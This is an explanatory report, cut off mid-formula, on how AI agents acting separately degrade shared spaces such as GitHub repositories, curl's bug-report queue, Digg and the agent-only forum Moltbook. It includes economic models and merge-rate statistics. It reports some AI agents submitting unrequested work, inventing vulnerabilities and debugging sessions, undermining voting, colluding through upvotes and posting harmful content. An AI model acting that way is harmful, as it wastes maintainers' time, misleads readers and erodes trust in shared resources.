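# How many AI agents acting separately can degrade shared wikis, forums and search indexes

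## What does it mean for agents to degrade a space they share?

Wikis, forums, code repositories and search indexes work because many people write to one place and many more read from it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, now do a growing part of the writing. An agent typically serves one user and isn't instructed to look after the shared space. When thousands of agents post, edit and vote at once, the space can become slower, less accurate or less trustworthy for everyone, although nobody intended to harm it.

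Transformers, the open-source machine-learning library that Hugging Face maintains, offers a small example. Someone filed a request to standardize how the library records models' outputs, a mechanical change across many files. Thirty-nine contributors each responded with a separate pull request (a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before it enters the project), and each made nearly the same change to a different model's file. According to Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026), one combined pull request could have replaced them all, and a maintainer who reviewed them one by one would repeat the same reasoning thirty-nine times.

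No single contributor did anything unreasonable, since the change had been requested and the files needed it. But coding agents had made such contributions very easy to produce, and the repository went from about 44 AI-written pull requests a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026, with the same small team reading them. Hugging Face describes the senders as mostly "not adversarial". Many are students and junior developers who think they are helping and can't tell whether their agent's output is correct. Some agents submit work without direct instruction from a person.

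### Terms

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself. The agents discussed here run on large language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines them by a loop: the model plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. A bot is an automated account that follows fixed, scripted rules. A bot that removes every edit containing a listed word keeps doing so whatever other accounts do, whereas an agent can try another approach when something blocks it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

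A shared space is any wiki, forum, submission queue or search index that many parties write to and read from. It degrades when it becomes measurably less useful to its users.

Two concepts from economics explain how a shared space can degrade without anyone wanting it to. An externality is a cost that an action imposes on others and the actor does not bear. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) applies this idea to producers of low-quality content, who count only the private cost of making it, while the full cost to society also includes harm to readers and loss of trust. In the Transformers case, the sender spends a few minutes and some computing, and does not have to compensate the reviewer for the hour spent on review. An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. A flood of easily made posts can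 therefore last even when every poster dislikes it, because no poster gains by stopping alone.

### Posting, editing and ranking

The harm depends on what the agents are doing in the space. Agents that post typically degrade it by adding more items than people can read, even if the items are neither false nor hostile. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports the same pattern in security work, where volunteer maintainers receive a stream of AI-written vulnerability reports that lack specifics.

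Editing changes what somebody else wrote, so its typical failure is a contested page, where two parties undo each other's changes and the text alternates between versions or settles on the one the more persistent party prefers. Similar clashes could happen in code. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, point out that coding agents may submit pull requests to the same repository at the same time, though these need not clash, since the agents may be working on unrelated files. Editing can also do damage without a conflict. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, imagine agents as "archivists" that continually reorganise a body of knowledge, and so affect which parts of it people can still find and understand.

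Ranking covers everything that decides what a reader sees first, including voting, reviewing and sorting. It fails when the order no longer reflects quality, either because agents cast the votes or because authors tailor their pages to the sorting system. TechSpot reports that Digg, a revived site where users vote on links, opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and shut on 14 March. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed agents and automated accounts that had undermined the voting. Mezzell also said that Digg had failed to find a place against established platforms, so the closure can't be attributed to false votes alone.

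A single product can fill more than one role. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, study cases in which one AI agent contributes code and another reviews it; Copilot and Codex, two widely used coding agents, appear in both roles. The failures also make each other worse. As the flood of content grows further beyond what anyone can read, readers depend more on the ranking, and a high place becomes more valuable to whoever can manipulate the ranking.

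### Why a wiki is not a fishery

The usual comparison is with a common-pool resource, which regrows over time and is shared by many users who are hard to exclude. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives fisheries, aquifers and pastures as examples and sets out the standard model of a fishery, in which the stock grows fastest at half the level the water can support. If boats catch fish faster than the stock regrows, the stock shrinks. Each boat still gains from one more trip, so with open access the total catch can exceed the regrowth.

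A wiki article is damaged by what people add to it, not by how many people read it, so the harm is more like pollution than overfishing. Reading does cost the host money for servers, though. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Automated crawlers accounted for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, and its bandwidth for multimedia downloads had grown by half since January 2024.

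A flood of writing uses up human attention. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) classes attention as a commons in the economist's sense, because attention that one party takes is gone for the others and it is hard to stop anyone from taking it. This includes the attention of moderators, a few people who supply their time for everyone else, often unpaid.

Trust is harder to pin down. Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, treats it as a stock $T$ between 0 and 1 that users jointly build up or run down:

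$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \alpha\, G\,(1-T) \;-\; \beta\, M\, T$$

Here $G$ is the average attention users give to credible material and $M$ the average they give to misinformation, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each repairs or harms trust. The model then closes a loop. When trust is high, credible material takes less effort to process and draws more attention; when trust is low, misinformation does. Suppose that all users are alike, that they respond only to the common level of trust, and that each has the same leaning $\eta$ towards misinformation. Dropping a small constant, attention becomes $G = (1-\eta)T$ and $M = \eta(1-T)$, and the equation reduces to

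$$\frac{dT}{dt} = T(1-T)\,\big[\alpha(1-\eta) - \beta\eta\big].$$

The sign of the bracket does not depend on $T$, so trust rises towards its ceiling if repair outweighs harm and falls towards zero if it doesn't. There is no stable level in between, and a slight change in users' leaning can change the outcome.

Malhotra compares trust to a fishery. Unlike fish stocks, which recover when fishing stops, trust in Malhotra's model recovers only while people attend to credible material, so a site that has lost its readers' trust can't regain it by waiting. This result follows from the equations Malhotra chose. The tests check whether the model behaves as designed and don't measure trust on a real site.

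### How to tell that a space has got worse

Complaints about "slop" are easy to collect and prove little. Several quantities can be counted instead, though each can mislead.

The most direct measure of degradation is the share of items that are useful. For code, a rough stand-in is the share of pull requests that maintainers merge. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that maintainers had merged 71%, from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. But a merge is evidence of usefulness only if somebody reviewed the code first, so a high merge rate can reflect tired reviewers as well as good code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites the analytics vendor Faros AI, which compared organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI adoption and found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged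 without any review in the periods of highest adoption.

Moderation load has to be considered alongside it. In the Faros AI comparison, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, although these were companies' own developers and much else may have changed between the two periods. Ehsani and colleagues also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests. In 228, no person had meaningfully engaged with the work before it closed, and another 142 duplicated a change that already existed in a different pull request. The duplicates matter most here because their code may be good, so better agents would raise the quality of each item without reducing that part of the load.

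For a wiki or a search index, accuracy matters more than acceptance. Measuring it means checking a sample of claims against their sources, which is slow. Noroozian and colleagues point out that AI text often looks careful but contains factual and sourcing errors, and that small communities, such as editors of minority-language encyclopedias, have the fewest people to catch those errors.

A shared space can lose variety even if its content stays accurate. Marchal and colleagues warn that if most agents learn from overlapping data and pursue similar objectives, they may converge on the same ways of gathering and framing information. Measuring this loss requires counting independent sources. Counting pages or web domains would miss it, since twenty pages that paraphrase one origin are one source.

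A last sign of degradation is a fall in contributors. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to comparable sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available, according to research that Noroozian and colleagues cite. The comparison makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, but it does not show that bad posts drove people away. Many may have taken their questions to ChatGPT instead.

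### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of multi-agent systems by how far the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. In one of their experiments, two models had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. When one model was trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, which call for yielding to opposite sides, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

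Conflict here means any case in which agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, even if none of them is hostile. To illustrate the selfish incentives behind such failures, Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Draining a common resource also counts as conflict. Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen because it comes at the expense of others. In a shared space, agents might collude by voting for each other's posts, or several might repeat a claim so that it seems to have independent support.

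The thirty-nine pull requests could be miscoordination or conflict, depending on what the contributors wanted. A note reading "I'll do all the files" would have solved the problem if they only wanted the change made, but not if each wanted a merged contribution to show an employer. Hugging Face does list career advancement among the motives. The distinction matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as agents get better at pursuing their principals' separate interests.

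The scheme does not address intent. A spammer who buys votes and a student who sends a redundant bug fix can both be parties to a conflict, though only the spammer means to deceive. Pricing programs may also learn that collusion is profitable, even if their developers never wanted them to collude. Showing that manipulation was deliberate requires separate evidence of what the principal was trying to do, because a forum damaged by careless members looks much the same as one damaged by malicious members.

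### Three kinds of evidence

Scripted bots have the longest record. Their rules are fixed and their edits are logged, so a researcher can often trace a dispute to the two rules that produced it. Researchers can learn from bots that interaction alone can cause harm, without any intent, but not how a program behaves when it can read an objection and change its approach.

People using AI tools supply most of the volume, and they do so in real communities that can be harmed. Most of the pull requests at Transformers are of this kind. These cases are useful for measuring the burden on a space, but they are weak evidence that agents caused it, because a person chose the task, started the tool and could have stopped.

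Evidence from autonomous agents is the most direct and the scarcest. It comes mainly from platforms built for agents, simulations, and a few incidents. For example, ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes roughly 18,000 posts that agents left on a dormant German wiki in 2026. Even in this evidence, the degree of autonomy is often a guess, because outsiders can rarely see an agent's instructions.

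Many sources do not make these distinctions clearly. Digg's account groups agents with other automated accounts. On GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, the label "agent-authored" covers both work an agent did alone and work a person guided closely, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb caution that finding AI on both sides of a review does not prove that humans were absent. The samples are also incomplete. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, and the site now lets projects cap outside submissions or turn pull requests off. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that a project that turns them off drops out of every later sample of new pull requests. If the most overloaded projects are the most likely to do this, studies of the remaining projects will understate the damage.

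## Why does cheap posting lead to a lasting flood?

A flood of low-value posts may continue as returns fall, even though most of the posts earn their posters next to nothing. A standard economic model called a contest explains why. In a contest, rivals spend money or effort, which they can't get back, to win a larger share of a fixed prize. On a forum, the prize is readers' attention, and rivals spend money or effort on producing and submitting posts.

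### The posting contest

Suppose that $n$ promoters post on the same forum. A promoter here is any person or agent that posts to draw attention to something. Readers' attention is worth $V$ to the promoters in total, each promoter's share of it equals their share of the promotional posts, and every post costs $c$. A promoter who makes $x$ posts while the rivals together make $Y$ is left with

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+Y} - c\,x.$$

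An extra post always wins some attention, but less than the post before it. The promoter keeps posting until the next post would bring in only what it costs, which happens when

$$V\,\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2} = c.$$

All the promoters are in the same position, so each makes the same number of posts and the rivals' total is $Y=(n-1)x$. Putting that into the condition gives

$$x = \frac{V(n-1)}{c\,n^2}.$$

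The promoters together make $V(n-1)/(cn)$ posts and spend $V(n-1)/n$ on them. Their total spending doesn't depend on $c$, the cost of a post, because when posts get cheaper the promoters make proportionally more of them.

With $V=100$, $n=10$ and $c=1$, each promoter makes 9 posts, and the ten of them spend a total of 90 to divide attention worth 100. Each spends 9 and receives attention worth 10, for a net gain of 1. If the cost per post falls to 0.01, as it might when an agent takes over the writing, each promoter makes 900 posts. The forum then receives 9,000 posts, and the promoters still spend a total of 90.

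At the original cost, the promoters would all do better if each made a single post, since each would then make a profit of 9 instead of 1. But a promoter whose nine rivals stick to one post each does best by making 21, which brings in 70 and costs 21, so the restraint doesn't last. Once everyone is posting heavily, a promoter who stops alone loses the remaining profit of 1, and the rivals divide the attention. The result is a spam equilibrium, in which heavy low-value posting persists because no promoter gains by being the only one to stop.

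The number of promoters has little effect on the total number of posts. At 0.01 per post, 10 promoters would make 9,000 posts in total and 1,000 promoters would make 9,990. Each of the 1,000 would make only about ten posts, so a flood can come from many people who each post a little.

### What happens when readers leave

So far the readers have stayed put however bad the forum gets. Suppose that it also holds 50 useful posts, each worth 10 to a reader, and that reading any post costs 1 in time and effort. Readers can't tell a useful post from a promotional one until they have read it. With $S$ promotional posts, a reader who picks one at random can expect to gain

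$$10\cdot\frac{50}{50+S} - 1,$$

which is positive only while more than one post in ten is useful. The forum can therefore carry at most 450 promotional posts before reading stops paying.

At a posting cost of 1, promoters make only 90 posts, and someone who reads everything spends 140 to get 500. At a cost of 0.01, promoters would make 9,000 posts, leaving one useful post in about 180, and readers would leave. But as readers leave, there is less attention to win, so promoters post less. At this cost they make 90 posts for each unit of $V$, the value of the remaining attention. Readers therefore stop leaving when $90V = 450$, or $V = 5$, where one post in ten is useful. If some readers came back, promoters would post more and push the useful share below one in ten again. If a few more left, the share would rise and reading would be worthwhile.

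| Cost per post | Promotional posts | Attention remaining | Promoters' joint profit | Net gain to a reader of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 450 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 450 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Cheaper posting eventually hurts the promoters too. Only the readers are worse off until the cost per post falls to 0.2. Below that, readers leave, and the promoters' joint profit falls from 10 to 0.5 even though each post costs them far less.

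The numbers are invented, and the model is only an illustration. It assumes that attention falls in proportion to the number of readers who leave, that useful posts take none of the attention the promoters compete for, and that posts reach readers unfiltered. The number of promotional posts the forum could carry depends heavily on the effort of reading them. It could carry 4,950 if readers could judge each post at a glance, with an effort of 0.1 instead of 1, but only 200 if posts grew so long-winded that each took an effort of 2.

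The least realistic assumption is that the supply of useful posts is fixed. People often write good answers because somebody reads them. Suppose instead that useful posts fall in proportion to attention, so that there are $V/2$ of them. Since the forum can carry nine promotional posts for each useful one, its limit is now $4.5V$, while the promoters still make $90V$. That exceeds the limit however few readers remain, so the forum empties. If ten of the fifty useful posts come from people who would write them anyway, the forum keeps about 1% of its original attention.

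### Email spam as a test of the model

Email is a good place to look for such an equilibrium because sending costs almost nothing and many spammers compete for the same inboxes. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam under remote control, and in March and April 2008 tracked roughly 1.5% of its output. They changed the links in those emails to lead to their own copies of the advertised sites and counted the visitors who tried to buy.

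The largest campaign in *Spamalytics*, for an online pharmacy, sent about 348 million emails over 19 days. Buytaert's blog post, also titled *Spamalytics*, reports one sale for every 12.5 million emails, or about 28 sales. A big network could still bring in more than $3.5 million a year by sending hundreds of millions of messages a day. But at that response rate, a sender who paid even a hundredth of a cent per email would spend $1,250 for each sale. The business depends on using other people's computers and keeping the cost per message very close to zero.

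Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for each dollar of revenue it brought in.

The low returns and the persistence both fit the posting contest. But neither study measured whether volume rose in proportion as the cost of sending fell, so they do not confirm the model's central prediction. People also kept using email, and mail providers built filters, which in the model's terms reduced the effort of reading. Storm was a network of scripted bots run by people who meant to deceive, so it is a poor guide to what well-meaning users of AI agents would do.

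### curl and the price of a false report

Shared projects usually have no inbox filter of that kind. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, notes that works built by many loosely organised contributors, such as free software and the scientific literature, depend on a step where someone accepts or rejects contributions. Williams compares the present flood's effect on this step to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a service by sending it more requests than it can handle. The preprint server arXiv, for example, now limits how many papers a person may submit.

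The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. For six years the project paid a bounty to people who reported security vulnerabilities. Unlike the prize in the posting contest, the bounty went only to reporters who were right. Even so, a report is worth sending whenever the bounty, multiplied by the chance of winning it, is worth more than the effort of producing the report. Once a chatbot could write a report in minutes, sending one was worthwhile even with a very small chance of winning.

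Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, examines one such report in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function it described did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugging session was invented. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) reports that the share of valid submissions fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty going. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, and people he banned could open a new account the next day.

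The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the official notice, which says the bounty tempted people to invent problems and that this overloaded the project. Reading the reports had been worthwhile when one in six was valid, but not when the rate fell to one in twenty or thirty. This is an example of the reader threshold, although the maintainers never put a figure on it.

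Reports to curl became more numerous and more accurate after the bounty ended, so money wasn't the whole cause. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post on Stenberg's blog, puts the volume at about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, and invented reports had practically disappeared. Ending the bounty may have driven off people who sent guesses, but AI tools were also improving during those months, and curl's record doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. More people sent accurate reports because real flaws had become easier to find, not because the bounty ended.

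### Accurate reports can flood a project too

The volume kept climbing. In May 2026, *The pressure* (2026), another post on the same blog, put it at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May. For a stretch in October, about ten arrived each day. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, so even at two hours each, ten reports would take twenty hours.

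In the model, readers can leave a bad forum, and this eventually restrains the promoters, but curl's maintainers don't think they can walk away from bad reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that refusing to read AI-assisted reports would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that some of the maintainers owe their customers secure releases. The project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities either. If curl declines to register a genuine one in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, somebody can appeal and have it registered anyway, Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The same post describes all the key maintainers as overloaded.

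Most of the items in this flood have some value, so it isn't a spam equilibrium in the strict sense, but as with spam, the senders create work that falls on other people. A reporter can now produce a working demonstration of a flaw with "a prompt or two", as Stenberg puts it, and others must then spend hours assessing it. The reports also run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so each one takes longer to read.

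The reports are also becoming less valuable. Many recent ones describe sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's AI checks open-source code. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. By most standards the reports were accurate, since 41 of the 45 identified something that needed fixing. But nearly two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still open, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in a programme that the project had asked to join.

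There is a strong case on the other side, much of it also from Stenberg. When the bounty closed, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Over roughly the year to October 2026, engineers at the security company Aisle used their AI tools to search curl's code for flaws, and their findings led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in the project. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg reports "nothing but positive experiences" of the collaboration. Aisle's staff have also contributed several dozen code changes to curl, taking on some of the work that most reporters leave to the maintainers. This probably explains much of why Aisle's reports were more welcome than others.

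It is unclear whether this kind of flood will last. In a comment under *High-Quality Chaos*, a developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, said the surge was clearing a long backlog, including bugs more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports afterwards. Stenberg is less hopeful, because the tools keep improving and every change to the code can add new flaws. There is even less reason to expect a flood of promotional posts to end, because advertising has no backlog to clear. A project may also get both kinds of flood in turn. If real flaws become rare while reports stay easy to produce, the share of useful reports will fall again.

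### How large is the flood of code?

Maintainers have to review pull requests as well as reports. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures cover the whole platform and don't show how many went to volunteers who hadn't asked for them.

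Afroz and colleagues tried to estimate the excess for established open-source projects. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular repositories, fitted a statistical model to the weekly numbers for 2023 and 2024, and used it to project the volume for 2025 if nothing had changed. The actual volume was 6.8% higher than projected, or about 520 extra pull requests a week. The share that maintainers merged was about 1% lower than projected.

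Those changes are modest for something the paper likens to a denial-of-service attack, and they are unevenly spread. Among people who contributed to a repository only once, the share of requests merged was 18% lower than projected, a fall from roughly one in two to two in five. But these people made only about 25 of the 520 extra requests a week, and the rest came from repeat contributors. Elastic's Kibana repository alone went from 364 requests a week to 545, a rise of 181, compared with 520 for the whole sample.

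The method also has no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. Afroz and colleagues removed accounts labelled as bots, which would exclude agents that post under such accounts, and they did not identify which of the remaining requests involved AI. They predicted that bug reports and other issues would rise, but these fell by 8%. However, the method also produced false effects for issues when they tested it on an earlier year. The study is fair evidence that strangers' contributions became less acceptable, but weak evidence about how much of the extra volume agents caused.

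In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as slop, and found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed at about that level for the next two months. The pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one. This matches the pattern of the contest with very many promoters, in which nobody posts heavily but the total is still large.

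Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any requests labelled as slop, and two of them, Transformers and the Python library Click, had 42% of the total. The real number is surely higher, since many projects close unwanted work without labelling it, but these figures don't show that every project is overwhelmed. Maintainers merged 0.6% of the labelled requests. That rate is a poor measure of AI-written code in general, because maintainers rarely expect to use work they label as slop. The median rejected request closed within about six hours, which is how long it stayed open rather than how long anyone spent reading it.

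The reward in these cases is seldom money. Contributors quoted by Afroz and colleagues mention people who "farm GitHub contributions for resumes", and mentors complain that AI users take the simple tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Projects have begun to block newcomers or to stop assigning tasks, and one mentor wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout. These accounts are so far anecdotes from people who were already worried, but if they are typical, they match the worse version of the reader model, in which the supply of useful work shrinks along with the attention.

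### How often do maintainers accept agents' work?

Maintainers merge many of agents' pull requests, which they presumably wouldn't do if most were worthless. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) compared 7,122 pull requests from five agents with about 6,600 from people in the same popular repositories. The shares below don't reflect what later happened to requests that were still open.

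| Author of the pull request | Share merged | Median hours until merged | Median hours until rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 | 4.6 |

Even Copilot's share is far above the one in ten at which reading stops being worthwhile in the illustration. Maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. These data come from the first months after several of the agents came out, and people and agents may also take on different tasks in different projects. When Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests from the same developers in the same projects, maintainers still merged those made with Claude Code less often than the human ones, according to *Reviewing Beyond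 the Change* (2026).

Later figures look better, but they depend heavily on what the researchers count. For Copilot, Ehsani and colleagues found 43%, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives 45%, and *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68%. The last study started from the same pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues but kept only closed ones that somebody other than the creator had commented on or reviewed, and that met a condition on the project's licence. This excludes requests that nobody had looked at, which make up much of a flood. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of a single dataset disagree even about whether agents' requests are more or less acceptable than people's.

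Many of the merges also involved little visible review. Codex's accepted requests closed in a median of 18 minutes, and Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found that requests from Codex and Cursor were typically merged with minimal interaction. In *The Rise of AI Teammates*, people's requests lacked a recorded review even more often than agents' did, at 75% compared with 58%. A developer who sets an agent to work on their own project has often checked the result before submitting it, or doesn't need anyone else's approval.

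Some of the quick merges may happen because reviewers are skimming. *3100 Opinions* draws on thousands of articles and forum posts by software developers, many of whom describe reviewers who skim when their workload grows. Polished code makes skimming easier because it looks safe. In the model's terms, a maintainer who skims can stay without doing all the reading, but risks letting faults through. These accounts are developers' opinions, not measurements, and the paper presents the mechanism as a theory for others to test.

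The averages also combine work from different kinds of senders. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Repositories that had never dealt with a given agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had already merged 20 or more of its requests accepted 70%. Some projects may have learned to use the agent well, and others may be run by people who approve whatever their own agent produces. Maintainers rejected 94% of fixes from accounts with no recorded connection to the project.

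## What happens on a forum where the members are AI agents?

On GitHub, people still decide which of the agents' contributions to accept. On Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, agents write, read and vote, and people are only allowed to watch. It opened in late January 2026 and soon became the largest public record of what AI agents do in a space they share. The record is hard to interpret because a person or a simple script can also post through an agent's account.

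### How agents join and who runs them

Moltbook's members typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. To sign an agent up, the owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent registers with one request to the site's server, and the owner confirms the account by email and a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026, *Form Without Function*). OpenClaw then wakes the agent at regular intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. As on Reddit, each post belongs to a topical community, other agents can comment on it or vote it up or down, and an agent collects "karma" from votes.

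The owner also writes files that set the agent's personality, topics and posting habits. Some owners give their agents much more freedom than others. In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) compares the agents to directed personas rather than independent actors.

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week of its launch. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 had posted or commented by 6 October. The paper also cites an investigation by Wiz, a cloud security company, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check that an account belonged to an agent, or to stop someone from registering thousands of accounts with a script.

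### How activity rose and fell

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. The decline began before Meta bought the site in March 2026. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the daily peak at 33,790 agents on 11 February. In early October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

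Most accounts were active only briefly. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 accounts in the first twelve days and found that the median account was visibly active for 2.48 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days, to 9 March, and found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had fallen silent more than two days before the end. Some of these agents may have come back, since two days is a short gap.

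The agents probably left because their owners lost interest and switched them off. A decline in the forum's quality is an unlikely cause, because an agent on a timer returns regardless of what it found last time, whereas a human reader may give up when too few posts are worth reading.

The checklist may explain some of the swings in volume. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. The first change, a limit on comments, had no visible effect, but large shifts followed the other five.

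| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88%, but their posts by only 6% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
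| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, which tells agents not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell by 48% |

These comparisons have no control group, and some of the changes came within days of each other. The cryptocurrency ban looks much weaker because all posting in the general community dropped at the same time, so the cryptocurrency share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If that share had stayed the same, the number of cryptocurrency posts would still have fallen by about 80%.

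The first row is more informative. When agents checked in more often, they produced new posts faster than other agents commented on them, and most posts went unanswered. In the posting contest, promoters flood a forum because attention is worth something to them. Many of Moltbook's agents had no such reward, and posted because they had read in a file that communities need participation. Thousands of separately owned agents read the same file, so one line in it could influence them all in the same way. For instance, every posting example in the archived files used the general community, and 63.4% of all posts went there.

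### How votes and attention are shared out

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everybody has the same amount to 1 when one party has everything. Price and colleagues calculated a Gini of 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes, so upvotes were far more concentrated than posts. Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. Upvotes were somewhat less concentrated in the longer sample in *Form Without Function*, where the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of them, while 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received none.

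A few posts may deserve most of the upvotes, so an unequal distribution isn't itself a fault. But Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the votes don't reflect quality. They found almost no correlation between a post's length and its upvotes (0.063), and the account with the most karma, about 235,000, had made only four posts. Length is a poor measure of quality, though, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence for their claim.

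The scarcity of downvotes is stronger evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 305 upvotes for every downvote in a snapshot of 122,438 posts up to 4 February. In the eight-month data, downvotes were 0.31% of all votes, compared with a typical 10 to 20% on Reddit, according to the estimate Zerhoudi and colleagues use. Votes on Moltbook can move a post up but almost never down. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful content in the *Form Without Function* data received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

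Attention also moves on quickly. To measure how quickly, De Marzo and colleagues took the number of comments $N(t)$ that a post had received by age $t$ and calculated its average growth over the previous half hour:

$$\gamma(t) = \left\langle \frac{N(t)}{N(t-30\text{ min})} \right\rangle - 1$$

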